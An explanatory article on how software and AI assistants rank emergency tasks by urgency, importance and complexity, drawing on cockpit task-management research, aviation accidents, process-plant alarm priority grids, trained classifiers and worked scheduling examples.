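# How AI assistants rank tasks by urgency and complexity in emergencies, and how the ranking can mislead

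## What does an assistant do when it ranks work in an emergency?

In an emergency, one person often faces several problems at once. When an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the pilots had to work through dozens of system messages while flying the aircraft. Plant controllers, emergency dispatchers and triage nurses likewise face more alarms, calls or patients than they can attend to, and they have to choose which to handle first. These situations are non-routine events, a term that covers failures, emergencies and anything else outside normal operation. The operator is the person who handles the event and decides what to do next. A task manager is software that lists, classifies and orders the operator's work. It may use fixed rules, a model trained on past cases, or a language model of the kind behind chatbots.

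Urgency is how soon someone must do a task to avoid harm, and importance is how much harm follows if nobody does it. A task can rate high on one and low on the other. A slow fuel leak in mid-ocean is very important but may still leave an hour to think, while a routine radio call needs an answer within seconds, though missing it often does little harm. Priority is a task's place in the order the task manager sets, usually based on urgency and importance together. Complexity is how many steps, information sources and dependencies a task has and how fast it changes, which affect how much time and attention it will take. Complexity should be rated separately because a long, intricate task can be safe to postpone, while a task as simple as flipping a switch can save the aircraft.

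### From a fault to a place on the list

To rank work, an assistant has to detect each item, classify it, rate it, place it in order among the others, decide what to display, and update the order as things change. In *Cockpit Task Management*, the Oregon State University engineer Ken Funk (1991) describes a situation that would require all six steps. A pilot approaching landing is setting engine power, with the engine readings on a shared cockpit screen, when the main electrical system fails. Software helping this pilot would have to detect the failure and classify it as an electrical fault. It would then have to estimate how long the repair can wait, what happens if nobody makes it, and how much of the pilot's attention it will take. The pilot needs an electrical display on the same screen to diagnose the fault, so the choice of what to show also determines which task the pilot can work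 on.

Funk's other paper titled *Cockpit Task Management*, in a NASA volume, takes the same case further. The pilot reasonably puts the repair first and suspends the power setting. If the repair takes a long time, the aircraft stays at its altitude longer than the air traffic controller expected and may meet other traffic there. The right order of tasks has changed, although no new alarm has sounded. A task manager that sorted the list only once, when the fault appeared, would now be giving bad advice.

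People and machines can divide these jobs in different ways. In the Task Support Subsystem, a prototype that Funk's group built for a flight simulator, pilots entered the tasks and their priorities before the mission. The software detected when to start each task, used those priorities to assign screens and reminded the pilot of neglected tasks. Its designers planned for a later system to compute the priorities itself. *The AgendaManager* (Funk and Braune, 1999) describes that later system.

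### The Everglades crash

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard broke off its approach to Miami because the crew suspected a fault in the nose landing gear. It climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west. The three flight crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit's spare seat became absorbed in the problem, which turned out to be a faulty indicator light. Meanwhile, the autopilot had disengaged by accident and the aircraft had begun a slow descent, as Chou and Funk recount in *Management of Multiple Tasks*. Funk quotes the accident board's finding that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments for the final four minutes. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

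The crew had the instruments and skill to stop the descent at almost any point in those minutes, but they divided their attention badly, and Funk finds three errors in how they did it. Nobody checked how the basic task of flying was going. The crew gave the indicator light too high a priority, which Funk offers only as a possible reason for the missed check. They also put everyone on the diagnosis, when one person could have worked on the light while another watched the altitude.

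Software that ranks only faults would not have helped this crew. Holding 2,000 feet was going well until the autopilot stopped maintaining the altitude, and a list of malfunctions would have put the landing gear first, quite possibly as the only item. To help, a task manager would have had to keep the ordinary work of flying on its list and detect when that work stopped going well.

### Funk's theory of cockpit task management

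For such moments, pilots learn early in training to aviate, navigate, communicate and manage systems, in that order. Funk and Braune define aviating as keeping the aircraft in the air and moving in the right direction, and navigating as working out where to go and how to get there. Communicating means talking within the crew and with air traffic control, and managing systems means monitoring and configuring the engines, hydraulics, fuel and the like. Ideally a pilot turns to a lower item only while the higher ones are going satisfactorily, but in the Everglades a systems problem displaced aviating.

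The rule sorts tasks by type and doesn't settle what to do with two tasks of the same type, or with a systems fault that threatens the whole flight. Funk's 1991 theory is meant to be more general. Every goal, such as reaching waypoint 8 on a route, has an initial event that makes it relevant, such as arriving at waypoint 7. A task is the process that achieves a goal. It is latent at first, pending when the initial event is imminent, and active once the event occurs, but it is in progress only while someone or something is working on it. Tasks draw on resources, including screens, hands, crew members and a pilot's capacity to think. Funk calls it a task conflict when the active tasks need more resources than the cockpit has. Some of them must then wait, so the tasks have to be put in order.

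The crew manages the conflict in a loop. They assess the situation and activate the tasks whose initial events have occurred. They judge whether each active task is on course to reach its goal, and drop those whose goals they have achieved, can no longer achieve or no longer need. They then work out what resources the remaining tasks require before setting priorities. They allocate resources in order of priority, which can mean interrupting a minor task and returning to it later. They then update the list and repeat the loop until they complete the mission or, if they cannot, bring the aircraft to a safe state.

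In this theory, setting priorities means comparing tasks in pairs. Each comparison takes into account how important and urgent each task's goal is, how well each task is going, and how well it is likely to go. Six active tasks make 15 pairs and ten make 45, which suggests why a crew under pressure might want help. The theory gives no weights for these factors, so it can't be used to determine whether a serious problem that can wait should rank above a less serious one that is urgent. Funk calls the account of goal priority highly simplified and notes that it leaves out air traffic control instructions, regulations and company policy.

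The 1991 paper uses the words importance and urgency without defining them. Oregon State University's *A Functional Model of Agenda Management*, a later outline of the same ideas, defines both. A goal is highly important if the goal of the whole mission can't be achieved without it, and highly urgent if the crew must achieve it soon. The outline also adds momentum as a factor, so that nearly finished work counts for more than work just begun.

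Necessity is a coarse test of importance. A safe landing normally requires both working landing gear and a safe altitude on the way there, so in the Everglades both goals would have passed. Urgency separates them, because only the gear could wait until the next approach. A graded scale would help further. Michael Freed proposed one in 2000, which Iani and Wickens (2004) review in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*. Freed defines urgency as the time remaining to perform a task and importance as the consequences of not performing it, then adds the task's duration and the consequences of interrupting whatever is under way. Iani and Wickens point out that Freed gave no data to validate this model.

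### How often crews get the order wrong

Funk's theory sets out what crews should do. To see how often crews depart from it, Chou, Madhavan and Funk (1996) reviewed summaries of 324 US accident reports from 1960 to 1989. Oregon State University's *Cockpit Task Management* (1997), the team's web version of the study, gives the full counts. The researchers set aside accidents due mainly to weather, mechanical failure and other unrelated causes, which left 76 (23%). In those, they identified 80 task-management errors. They then applied the same error categories to 470 reports of incidents, meaning near-accidents or events that seriously compromised safety, which pilots and controllers had filed anonymously with NASA. Of these reports, 231 (49%) contained task-management errors.

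| Type of error | Errors in accidents | Share of the 76 accidents | Errors in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a task (too early, too late, wrongly or never) | 35 (44%) | 46% | 145 (42%) |
| Ordering tasks (priority too high or too low) | 24 (30%) | 32% | 122 (35%) |
| Ending a task (too early, too late, wrongly or never) | 21 (26%) | 28% | 82 (23%) |

The shares of accidents add up to more than 100% because some accidents involved more than one type of error. A later paper, *Cockpit Task Management and Task Prioritization in a VR Flight Environment* (Stasch and Mack, 2023), gives 28% for ordering and 32% for ending, the reverse of what the counts support.

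Two other accidents illustrate the remaining categories. In Houston in 1980, a commuter aircraft lost power in one engine on take-off, and the captain never began the procedure for flying on the other; seven people died. In Detroit in 1984, a captain continued a landing through hail, heavy rain and turbulence when it was time to abandon it. Both look like failures of timing, but either could have begun as a failure of ordering, because, as the Oregon State University team points out, a crew that gives too much weight to one task will start the next one late. Ordering errors may therefore cause many of the failures in the largest category, and the team concluded that people designing remedies should perhaps give ordering the most attention.

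These figures show that the problem is common, but I would not rely on the decimals in any single row.

The same people devised the theory, screened the reports and classified the errors, all knowing how each flight had ended. Every accident that passed the screening contained a task-management error, so the screening largely determined the 23% figure. The incident data are also inconsistent, listing 133 incidents with ordering errors but only 122 ordering errors. Oregon State University does not call the errors the primary causes of the accidents, but holds that most of the accidents would probably not have happened without them.

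### How pilots order tasks themselves

It is fair to compare a machine's ranking with the order people choose unaided, which depends partly on how loud an alarm is as well as on the danger behind it. In two part-task simulator studies, which reproduced only some of a pilot's work, researchers asked pilots what had decided their order and identified 12 factors. In the resulting model, three factors have the main influence: consistency with procedure, importance to flight safety, and salience, which is how strongly a signal draws attention. However, what pilots report can differ from what they do. In research by Colvin that Iani and Wickens summarise, pilots named a task's degree of completion, procedure and importance as their reasons, but importance strongly affected their behaviour and completion had only a limited effect.

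Iani and Wickens tested salience directly with 40 pilots in a simulator. During the last of three approaches, a weather system changed direction, which could make the shorter route to the airport unsafe. The map on the display showed the change to all the pilots, and half of them also heard about it in a call from air traffic control. With a standard display, 40% of the pilots who heard the call reported afterwards that they had noticed the change, and none of those who had only the map did. With a display that drew the flight path as a tunnel, the figures were 80% and 40%. Each figure rests on about ten pilots and on their memory of the flight. Still, many pilots did not notice information that was on their screen, so they could not rank it.

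Ranking tasks by the trained aviate-first rule can also go wrong. In *Flight Crew Task Management in Non-Normal Situations*, Schutte and Trujillo gave 16 airline pilots command of a simulated ocean crossing with a large fuel leak near one engine, which no checklist covered. The best response was to shut the engine down and divert. Of the eight pilots who ordered their own work by the aviate-first rule, seven left the engine running and ran low on fuel. The four who first dealt with whatever seemed most threatening all shut it down, after 57 minutes on average. Three others, who let events and interruptions determine what they did next, also shut it down, but took about 89 minutes.

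The rule worked better as a way of monitoring the flight. All five pilots who used it to check periodically on the rest of the flight shut the engine down, and some noticed evidence of the leak as they checked, such as rudder movement compensating for uneven thrust. The scenario was a hard test of the rule as a work plan, because the emergency fell in the category the rule puts last and another pilot was already flying the aircraft. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of the recordings to decide which strategy each pilot had used. Even so, a task manager that simply applied the rule would have ranked this leak below routine flying.

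People also get worse at ordering tasks as work piles up. In a simulator experiment by Chou, Madhavan and Funk, participants more often attended to the lower-priority task first when the tasks demanded more of their eyes, hands and thought, or when more tasks coincided on a harder route. The data came from only eight people, and Oregon State University describes the participants as mostly engineering students with no flying experience. Research on how experienced pilots set priorities was scarce for a long time, and Damos and Tabachnick remarked on the shortage in *Cockpit Task Prioritization* (2001).

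More cockpit automation has not clearly made pilots better at ordering tasks. Funk and Braune report a comparison of 210 incident reports from pilots of advanced aircraft with 210 from pilots of traditional ones. Ordering errors appeared in 28 of the advanced-aircraft reports and 15 of the traditional-aircraft reports. Voluntary reports cannot give a true error rate for either kind of aircraft, but the difference does not fit the assumption that a more capable machine makes it easier for its operator to choose what to do next.

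## How is an urgency rating calculated?

A task manager uses a calculation in place of the operator's judgment of what should come first. Designers mostly use fixed classes, a matrix of consequence against time, a weighted score, or a classifier trained on past cases. Fixed classes come closest to rating urgency alone. The other methods usually mix in importance, so their output is a priority rating even if the screen labels it urgency.

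### Fixed classes on the flight deck

Engineers set the urgency rating of almost every alert in an airliner before the aircraft carries passengers. In the United States, they follow the hierarchy in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a Federal Aviation Administration rule. A warning is for a condition the crew must know about and respond to immediately. A caution is for a condition they must know about immediately but can respond to later. An advisory is for a condition they should know about, though not immediately, and that may need no response.

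So the designer asks whether the crew must know now and whether they must act now. The answers also determine how the alert looks and sounds. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), reserves red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. An advisory normally appears only as a message in a place the pilots scan from time to time.

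In flight, the software mostly looks up urgency classes that engineers have already assigned. When a sensor reading crosses a limit, the software finds the matching condition in its table and issues the alert with the assigned class. If several alerts arrive together, time-critical warnings come first, such as those for windshear or terrain close below. Other warnings follow, then cautions, then advisories. Only one alert should sound at a time, and a more urgent alert must interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response.

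The order within a class of alerts is less strict. The FAA accepts a list with either the most recent or the highest-priority alert on top. The two orders can differ greatly, because the newest of nine cautions may well be the least important.

The table can account for some circumstances. An alert may move up a class in certain phases of flight. Designers can also inhibit an alert, or stop it from appearing, when it would dangerously distract the crew, add nothing useful, or repeat what a higher-level alert already covers because both result from the same failure. Each adjustment needs another input, such as the phase of flight, and someone has to think of it in advance. The FAA asks manufacturers to document the order of alerts within each class and the reasons for it, and to show that delaying or inhibiting an alert does not harm safety.

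Rules for ordering simultaneous alerts are fairly recent. The previous US rule took effect in 1977 and dealt only with coloured lights. The FAA noted in reviewing it that it did not cover simultaneous alerts. The current US rule dates from November 2010, and the European regulator issued its counterpart in June 2011.

Fixed classes are fast and predictable, and pilots can learn them. But the table has no entry for a condition nobody anticipated. The classes also reflect urgency rather than importance, so a slow fuel leak could rank below a less serious fault that needs immediate action. They also don't indicate how long the response will take.

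### Consequence against time in process plants

Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms have the same problem with far more alarms. The number of alarms per operator has grown from fewer than 100 in past decades to roughly 4,000, according to *Enhancing Alarm Prioritization in the Alarm Management Lifecycle* (Parsa, Hassall and Naderpour, 2021).

Plants draw on several related standards. The International Society of Automation publishes ISA 18.2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted into an international standard, IEC 62682. Its second edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. It first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Under the IEC standard, a plant writes an "alarm philosophy", a document that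 includes its method for assigning priorities.

The most common method is a grid, according to *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, which gives the grid's two inputs as the severity of the consequences and the maximum time available to respond. A team of engineers and operators typically fills in the grid one alarm at a time. An invented storage tank can illustrate the steps.

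The team first asks whether the condition is abnormal and whether an operator has to respond, as an engineer explains in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. If an operator never needs to respond, the system should log the event without raising an alarm. Here the tank is overfilling and somebody must close a valve, so the team keeps the alarm.

The next step is to rate severity, the grid's measure of importance. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) measures it by the effects on people, equipment, the environment and production. Some companies reuse an existing scale. The chemical company Solvay aligned its grid with its corporate risk documents so that the same overflow would count as equally serious in a safety study and on an alarm screen, according to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*. When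 an event causes several kinds of harm, the team can use the worst one and then adjust for urgency, as in a sample matrix in E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*. Suppose an overflow would hurt nobody but would pollute a stream, and the team rates the pollution as major harm.

The team then works out how long the operator has to act. The alarm sounds when the liquid is 60 cm below the rim, and the level normally rises by 2 cm a minute, which leaves 30 minutes. Closing the valve takes 5 minutes to stop the flow, so the operator has 25 minutes to act. Control Global calls this the maximum operator delay time. Engineers can estimate much of this from records of earlier alarms and responses. They also need to know the longest time an operator would take. If that exceeds 25 minutes, a higher priority won't prevent an overflow, and the plant needs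 an earlier alarm or an automatic shut-off.

Finally, the team reads the priority from the grid. This one is invented too:

| Time left to act | Minor harm | Major harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | Low | Low | Medium |
| 10 to 30 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10 minutes | Medium | High | High |

With major harm and 25 minutes, the tank alarm gets a medium priority.

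The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends that a plant use no more than four alarm priorities, assign them by written rules and prevent operators from changing them. It also sets a target of about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at the next level up and 5% at high priority.

Plants have missed this target badly. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the same 80/15/5 recommendation with actual figures of 25/40/35 across several industries. It also reports an average of 1,500 alarms a day in petrochemical plants, against a recommended 144. Together, these figures imply about 525 high-priority alarms a day, where the guidance would allow about seven. The figures are old, but they show how the method can fail even when everyone follows the steps. A team that rates each alarm separately can find a plausible disaster behind many of them, and the grid doesn't force the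 team to choose between them.

An ordinary grid also doesn't adjust when conditions in the plant change. If the tank starts filling three times as fast, the liquid reaches the rim in 10 minutes and the operator has only 5 minutes to act. The alarm should now be rated "high", but it is still marked "medium" because the team calculated its priority for normal filling. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends that the system take context into account. After an emergency shutdown, for example, it should remove the expected alarms about stopped pumps and low pressures from the main display, but keep the alarm for a valve that has failed to close.

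The grid also doesn't order alarms within a category, and Parsa and colleagues point out that each category in a complex plant can contain hundreds or thousands of them. They propose drawing the alarms as a network, with an arrow from each alarm to any that will follow if nobody acts. Alarms closest to an automatic shutdown get the highest priority. Alarms with many outgoing arrows go in another high category, because neglecting one sets off many others. In a test on a simulated chemical plant, the method gave results similar to those of a team workshop, in less time. It works from design documents, so it can be used before the plant has any operating history. But a step along the network might take seconds or hours, so closeness to a shutdown doesn't measure the time remaining.

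### Four tasks and too little time

An invented example shows how much the order within a class can matter. One operator has four tasks and can do only one at a time, without interruption. If a task is finished after its deadline, its full harm occurs; otherwise, none does.

| Task | Harm if late | Minutes to deadline | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 |
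| D | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Sorting by urgency alone means taking the task with the earliest deadline first, which gives the order B, D, C, A. The operator finishes B at minute 1, D at minute 4 and C at minute 6, all on time. A then runs until minute 14, two minutes late, and the operator incurs a harm of 10, the largest on the list.

Sorting by importance alone gives the order A, C, D, B. The operator finishes A at minute 8, well before its deadline, but by then the other three deadlines have passed. The total loss is 11.

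The order B, C, A, D does much better. B ends at minute 1, C at minute 3 and A at minute 11, so only D is late, for a loss of 3. No order has a smaller loss. The four tasks take 14 minutes and the last deadline is at minute 12, so at least one task must be late. Finishing only B late would mean a loss of only 2, but the other three tasks take 13 minutes, which is still too long.

Sorting tasks by deadline is enough when there is time for all of them, because if any order meets every deadline, this one will. It fails when there is too much work, which is when an operator would want help. The useful decision then is which task to sacrifice, and a simple sort doesn't make that decision.

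A grid doesn't make it either. Suppose harm above 5 counts as severe and a deadline within 6 minutes counts as soon. C is both severe and soon, so it gets a high priority. A is only severe, and B and D are only soon, so a typical grid would rate all three as medium. The operator could take these three in any order after C, and the loss ranges from 3 to 13 depending on the order.

### Weighted scores

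A weighted score removes most ties by giving each task its own number. The designer puts every factor on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Oregon State University's outline lists factors to choose from, including momentum, but no weights.

The weights turn out to matter a great deal. For the four tasks, let harm be one factor and let urgency be 12 minus the minutes to the deadline. That gives A no urgency points, B nine, C six and D seven. The share of the weight that goes to harm then determines the order:

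| Weight on harm | Weight on urgency | Order | Tasks late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | B, D, C, A | A | 10 |
| 40% | 60% | B, C, D, A | D, A | 13 |
| 51% | 49% | C, B, A, D | D | 3 |
| 55% | 45% | C, A, B, D | B, D | 5 |
| 70% | 30% | A, C, D, B | C, D, B | 11 |

When the weight on harm is 51%, the score produces an order as good as the best one, with a loss of 3. At 49%, D overtakes A and the loss rises to 13, which is worse than either simple sort. The loss stays at 3 only when the weight is between 50% and about 53%. A designer who chose equal weights because they seemed fair would leave A and D tied, and the software might break that tie by alphabetical order or time of arrival.

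Other formulas have the same weakness. Dividing each task's harm by its minutes to the deadline gives C, A, B, D and a loss of 5, which is decent, but the formula does not reflect that doing B first would add almost no loss. Each score is based on one task alone, but the loss depends on the order of all the tasks. Software can avoid this problem by comparing whole orders. Four tasks have only 24 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly. However, this requires an estimate of how many minutes each task takes, and an error in that estimate can change which order is best.

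Adding factors together also lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. A trivial task can outrank a threat to life if it gets enough points for being urgent and nearly finished. A fixed rule that overrides the score prevents this. E2G gives the example of a plant that puts every alarm for an immediate danger to life or health in the highest class, regardless of the rest of the calculation.

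### Classifiers trained on past cases

A trained classifier relies on examples instead of weights chosen by a designer. Developers collect past items with known ratings and convert each item's text or sensor readings into numbers. A program then adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its output matches the known ratings, or labels, as closely as possible. For a new item, the classifier calculates a probability for each possible rating, and the software typically displays the most probable one.

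*A new hazard event classification model via deep learning and multifractal* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier of this kind, built from hazard studies of 18 industrial processes. In a hazard study, specialists go through a plant piece by piece and record what could deviate from normal, the causes and consequences, and what would prevent it. Each entry has a severity and a likelihood from 1 to 5, and an overall risk from 1 to 4. The classifier converts the text of an entry into numbers with BERT, an earlier kind of language model, then extracts patterns from them to predict the three levels. It did better than the other classifiers tested, especially on severity.

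The classifier's training labels are still human judgements, and some look odd to an outsider. One entry describes excess pressure that could damage equipment and cause leaks, fire and explosion, and is rated severity 3, for serious injury. Another describes a cold pipeline that could freeze, block and leak, and is rated higher, at severity 4, for a disabling injury. The specialists may have had good reasons that depended on the two plants. The classifier is given only the wording and the rating, so it learns to reproduce the rating whether or not the reasons were good.

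The three levels also don't indicate a deadline. A classifier trained on these studies can estimate how bad an event would be and how often it occurs, but not how many minutes remain, because the studies don't include that data. A task manager for live emergencies would have to get the remaining time from sensors or a model of the process.

Serious events are also rare in the training data, as Wang and colleagues note about theirs. If a plant met the target of 5% high-priority alarms, a classifier that never rated an alarm high-priority would still be about 95% accurate at telling whether alarms were high-priority. A useless system can therefore have high overall accuracy. Recall, the share of truly high-priority items that the classifier finds, is more informative.

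Displaying only the most likely class also discards information. Suppose a classifier gives an alert a 55% chance of being an advisory, 30% of being a caution and 15% of being a warning. The screen would show an advisory. If missing an advisory does 1 unit of harm, a caution 10 and a warning 100, the expected harm of missing this alert is 0.55 + 3 + 15 = 18.55, which is more than the harm of missing a certain caution. Ranking by expected harm would put the alert well up the list.

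Developers can train on outcomes instead of ratings, for example on whether a patient later needed intensive care. This avoids copying the raters' opinions, but outcomes also depend on how people responded. If a nurse spots a dangerous condition and gets the patient treated quickly, the record may look much like that of someone who was never in danger. A classifier trained on enough such records could learn to rate the danger signs as harmless. Outcome data also take time to accumulate. Parsa and colleagues point out that data-driven methods for ranking alarms need records from every mode of operation, so engineers can't use these methods while they are still designing the plant. Language models can produce a rating without any records from the site, although they too have learned from text in which people made such judgements.

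### How far experts agree on the labels

A classifier trained on experts' labels can be only as consistent as those experts. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how such labels were made. The team was building a system to pick out events in video from patrol robots and needed to know which events mattered most to the police.

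The researchers drew up 40 candidate events from 13,234 campus crime records and ten public video collections. Five officers from five agencies, with 7 to 22 years of experience, judged whether each event was relevant and rated its importance and urgency from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped eight events, including six that every officer had judged irrelevant. They then used k-means clustering to sort the remaining 32 into four groups with similar average ratings, which became the levels emergency, urgent, moderate and advisory. The officers' written suggestions added six more events, for a total of 38. These six had no survey ratings, so the team set their levels through interviews.

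The officers agreed most about emergencies, such as shootings, robbery and arson. They rated the urgency of these events 6.27 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.79. Even so, a few ratings must have been at or near the bottom of the seven-point scale to produce that much spread around so high an average. The officers disagreed most about moderate events, where the standard deviation was 2.39 for importance and 2.88 for urgency. The highest possible value on this scale is about 3, which would mean half the ratings were 1 and half were 7. A "moderate" urgency rating was therefore often the average of officers who thought an event very urgent and officers who thought it hardly urgent.

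Clustering on averages hides disagreement between ratings. An event rated 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 has the same average as an event rated 4 five times, so both would be put in the same group. A classifier trained on the resulting labels would treat both as settled cases of medium priority. Recording the spread as well as the average would at least let the software mark the first event as disputed.

Some of the final levels would also surprise an operator in a different job. Medical emergencies are "urgent", the same level as an unattended pet, and a person falling is only "moderate". Wrong-way driving is "advisory", below jaywalking and illegal parking. With five raters, one or two unusual answers can change an event's level substantially, and these officers were thinking about what police should watch for in robot video. Reusing their labels to rank ambulance calls would be a serious mistake.

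More raters would make the averages more stable but would not remove all of the disagreement, because part of it comes from the events themselves. In interviews, the officers said the same event might deserve attention in one agency and not in another, depending on staffing and local priorities. One said a parked vehicle could be there for a delivery or to prepare for a crime. A label for "parked vehicle" has to cover both, so the software needs more context to rate either one properly.

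## How is a task's complexity rated, and how should it affect the order?

Finding the best order for tasks A to D required knowing how many minutes each one takes. In a real emergency, a task manager has to estimate those times, often from how complex each task looks. Complexity should affect the order through the time, attention and help a task needs, not by making the task more urgent.

### Wood's three kinds of complexity

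*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) breaks every task into products, required acts and information cues. Products are what the task has to achieve, and cues are the information a person must take in while doing it. Component complexity is the number of different acts and cues. Coordinative complexity is how far they depend on one another, for example in their order or timing. Dynamic complexity is how much they change while the person is working. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a review of when to use AI at work, adds that tasks with many dependencies often need scheduling of their own, and that changing tasks need monitoring.

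A simulated emergency in a formaldehyde plant shows how the ratings can differ. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, ran it with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students. A pump draws methanol out of a tank while nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the operator has to switch to a backup supply, which starts slowly, and adjust the pump to keep the pressure from falling, which in the worst case would make the tank implode.

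This task has low component complexity, with two main acts and a few readings to watch. Its coordinative complexity is moderate, because the right pump setting depends on how much nitrogen is arriving. Its dynamic complexity is high because the flow keeps changing, so a setting that was right a minute ago may now be wrong.

Amazu and colleagues gave the scenario a single label, "medium". They labelled another scenario "high". In that one, the operator had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes after a cooling fault. It was also the only scenario with an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The "high" label therefore covers both the task and the distractions around it, so a poor result wouldn't show which of them caused it.

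### Steps, systems and minutes

Simpler measures are easier to put into software. A task manager can read the number of steps off a checklist, but that number reflects only component complexity. Checking twenty switches in a fixed order may be easier than adjusting three valves that affect one another. The number of systems involved is a rough sign of coordinative complexity, though two systems can interact more than five that only share a power supply.

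The most important measure for scheduling is a task's expected duration, which should separate minutes of work from minutes of waiting. Suppose a backup generator takes one minute to start and ten to warm up. Software that records only "11 minutes" may postpone it as a long job, even though the operator should probably start it early and do something else while it warms up.

### Complexity in nuclear safety analysis

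Analysts of nuclear plants rate a task's complexity to estimate how likely a crew is to make an error. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains one such method. The analyst starts from a basic error rate, which is 1 in 1,000 for a simple action such as pressing a button, and adjusts it for up to eight factors, including complexity.

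A task gets the normal complexity level if it has little ambiguity and a manageable number of variables. An unusual start-up in which the crew must connect backup power by hand is moderately complex. An unfamiliar equipment set-up that involves defeating the safety interlocks on valves is highly complex. An easier level covers an "obvious diagnosis", such as a straightforward turbine shutdown that the crew has practised. Many alarms may sound, but they all point to the same cause. A rating based on the number of cues alone would treat this task as complex, even though the extra cues make it easier to diagnose.

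In SPAR-H, analysts rate available time separately from complexity, by comparing the time the crew has with the time the task requires. A complex action takes longer, so an analyst may be tempted to count the same problem twice by marking the action down for both complexity and lack of time. Whaley and colleagues warn against this and advise marking down only the main cause of difficulty, unless complexity and lack of time are each a problem in their own right. For example, the main cause is lack of time if the crew's main obstacle is having five minutes to act, and complexity if it is that several systems have failed and the instruments contradict one another.

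The US regulator is exploring a move to a newer method called IDHEAS-ECA, according to Hunter, Pan and colleagues. It separates the two even more clearly, by calculating one probability that the crew runs out of time and another that it makes a thinking error. Neither method can rate a live emergency by itself. Amazu and colleagues point out that analysts apply such methods before or after an event, in several steps that need expert judgement. A task manager could store the resulting ratings, but it would have to detect when conditions no longer matched them.

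### What the rating is for

A complexity rating can be used to estimate how long a task will take, decide who should do it, or warn the operator that it needs undivided attention. Each use requires different information. A twenty-step checklist may take a long time but be easy to hand to a colleague, while balancing the methanol tank may take only a few minutes during which the operator can't safely look away.

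Irons and colleagues distinguish between software that does a whole task, software that advises a person, and a person and software working it out together. The research they review suggests that software can make complex tasks easier by gathering and analysing information, but that these tasks are less suitable for full automation. One reason is that automation copes badly with changing situations, though some of the evidence for this dates from 2009 and software has become far more capable since. A second reason is less affected by that progress, which is that people find it harder to spot and correct the software's mistakes as tasks become more complex.

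Before handing over a task, the operator also needs to know how long the software will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked language models to predict their own running times on 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task only twice, which suggests it was judging time by complexity. The sample is small, and the other three models scored close to chance.

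Newer agents still tend to overestimate how long their work will take. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), most forecasts by the agents tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, exceeded the real running time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a mistake known as the planning fallacy. A task manager that compares an operator's estimate with an agent's may therefore leave too much work with the operator.

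A warning about attention matters most when an interruption could do harm. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an engine fire on American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007. The pilots interrupted the fire checklist several times for other jobs, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. US accident investigators concluded that the delay in critical steps, including cutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to later failures. Each interruption may have been short and reasonable, but a task manager could have marked the checklist to be finished before anything that could wait.

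### Why complexity and urgency need separate ratings

A designer who adds complexity to an urgency score has to decide whether it should raise or lower a task's rank. Neither choice works as a general rule. If complexity is measured in minutes, doing the longest of the four tasks first gives the order A, D, C, B and a loss of 11. Doing the shortest first gives B, C, D, A and a loss of 13. The best order has a loss of 3 and puts the longest task third.

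A merged score is also hard to act on. A task might score 8 out of 10 because it is due in two minutes, in which case the operator should start it now, or because it is complex, in which case the operator may need a colleague or a quiet half hour later.

It is better to record a task's deadline and duration separately, then subtract the duration from the deadline to find the latest start time. Task A is due at minute 12 and takes 8 minutes, so the operator must start it by minute 4. Suppose the software rates A as simple and allows only 4 minutes for it. A can then apparently wait until minute 8, and the order B, D, C, A seems to meet every deadline, with A finished at minute 10. In fact, A finishes two minutes late, for a loss of 10, just as it did when the tasks were sorted by deadline. The software had the right deadline and harm for every task, but it put A too late in the order because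 it underestimated A's complexity.

The operator may not notice the mistake until starting A at minute 6, when it is too late to save A. Examining A briefly at the start could have prevented this. Even if that takes the whole first minute and gets no work done, B, C and A can all still finish on time, and the loss is still only 3.

Overestimating A can do the same damage. If the software allows 12 minutes for A, saving it seems to mean missing the other three deadlines, for a loss of 11, while giving it up seems to lose only 10. The software again chooses B, D, C, A, and the operator loses A even though there was time to save it.

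### The same task can be harder for another operator

The right estimate for A also depends on who is doing the task. Whaley and colleagues note that a situation can be simple for a well-trained crew but very complex for an inexperienced one. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* explains this by the number of pieces of information a person must consider together, which depends on what they already know. An experienced controller may recognise five readings as one familiar fault, while a trainee has to work out how they fit together.

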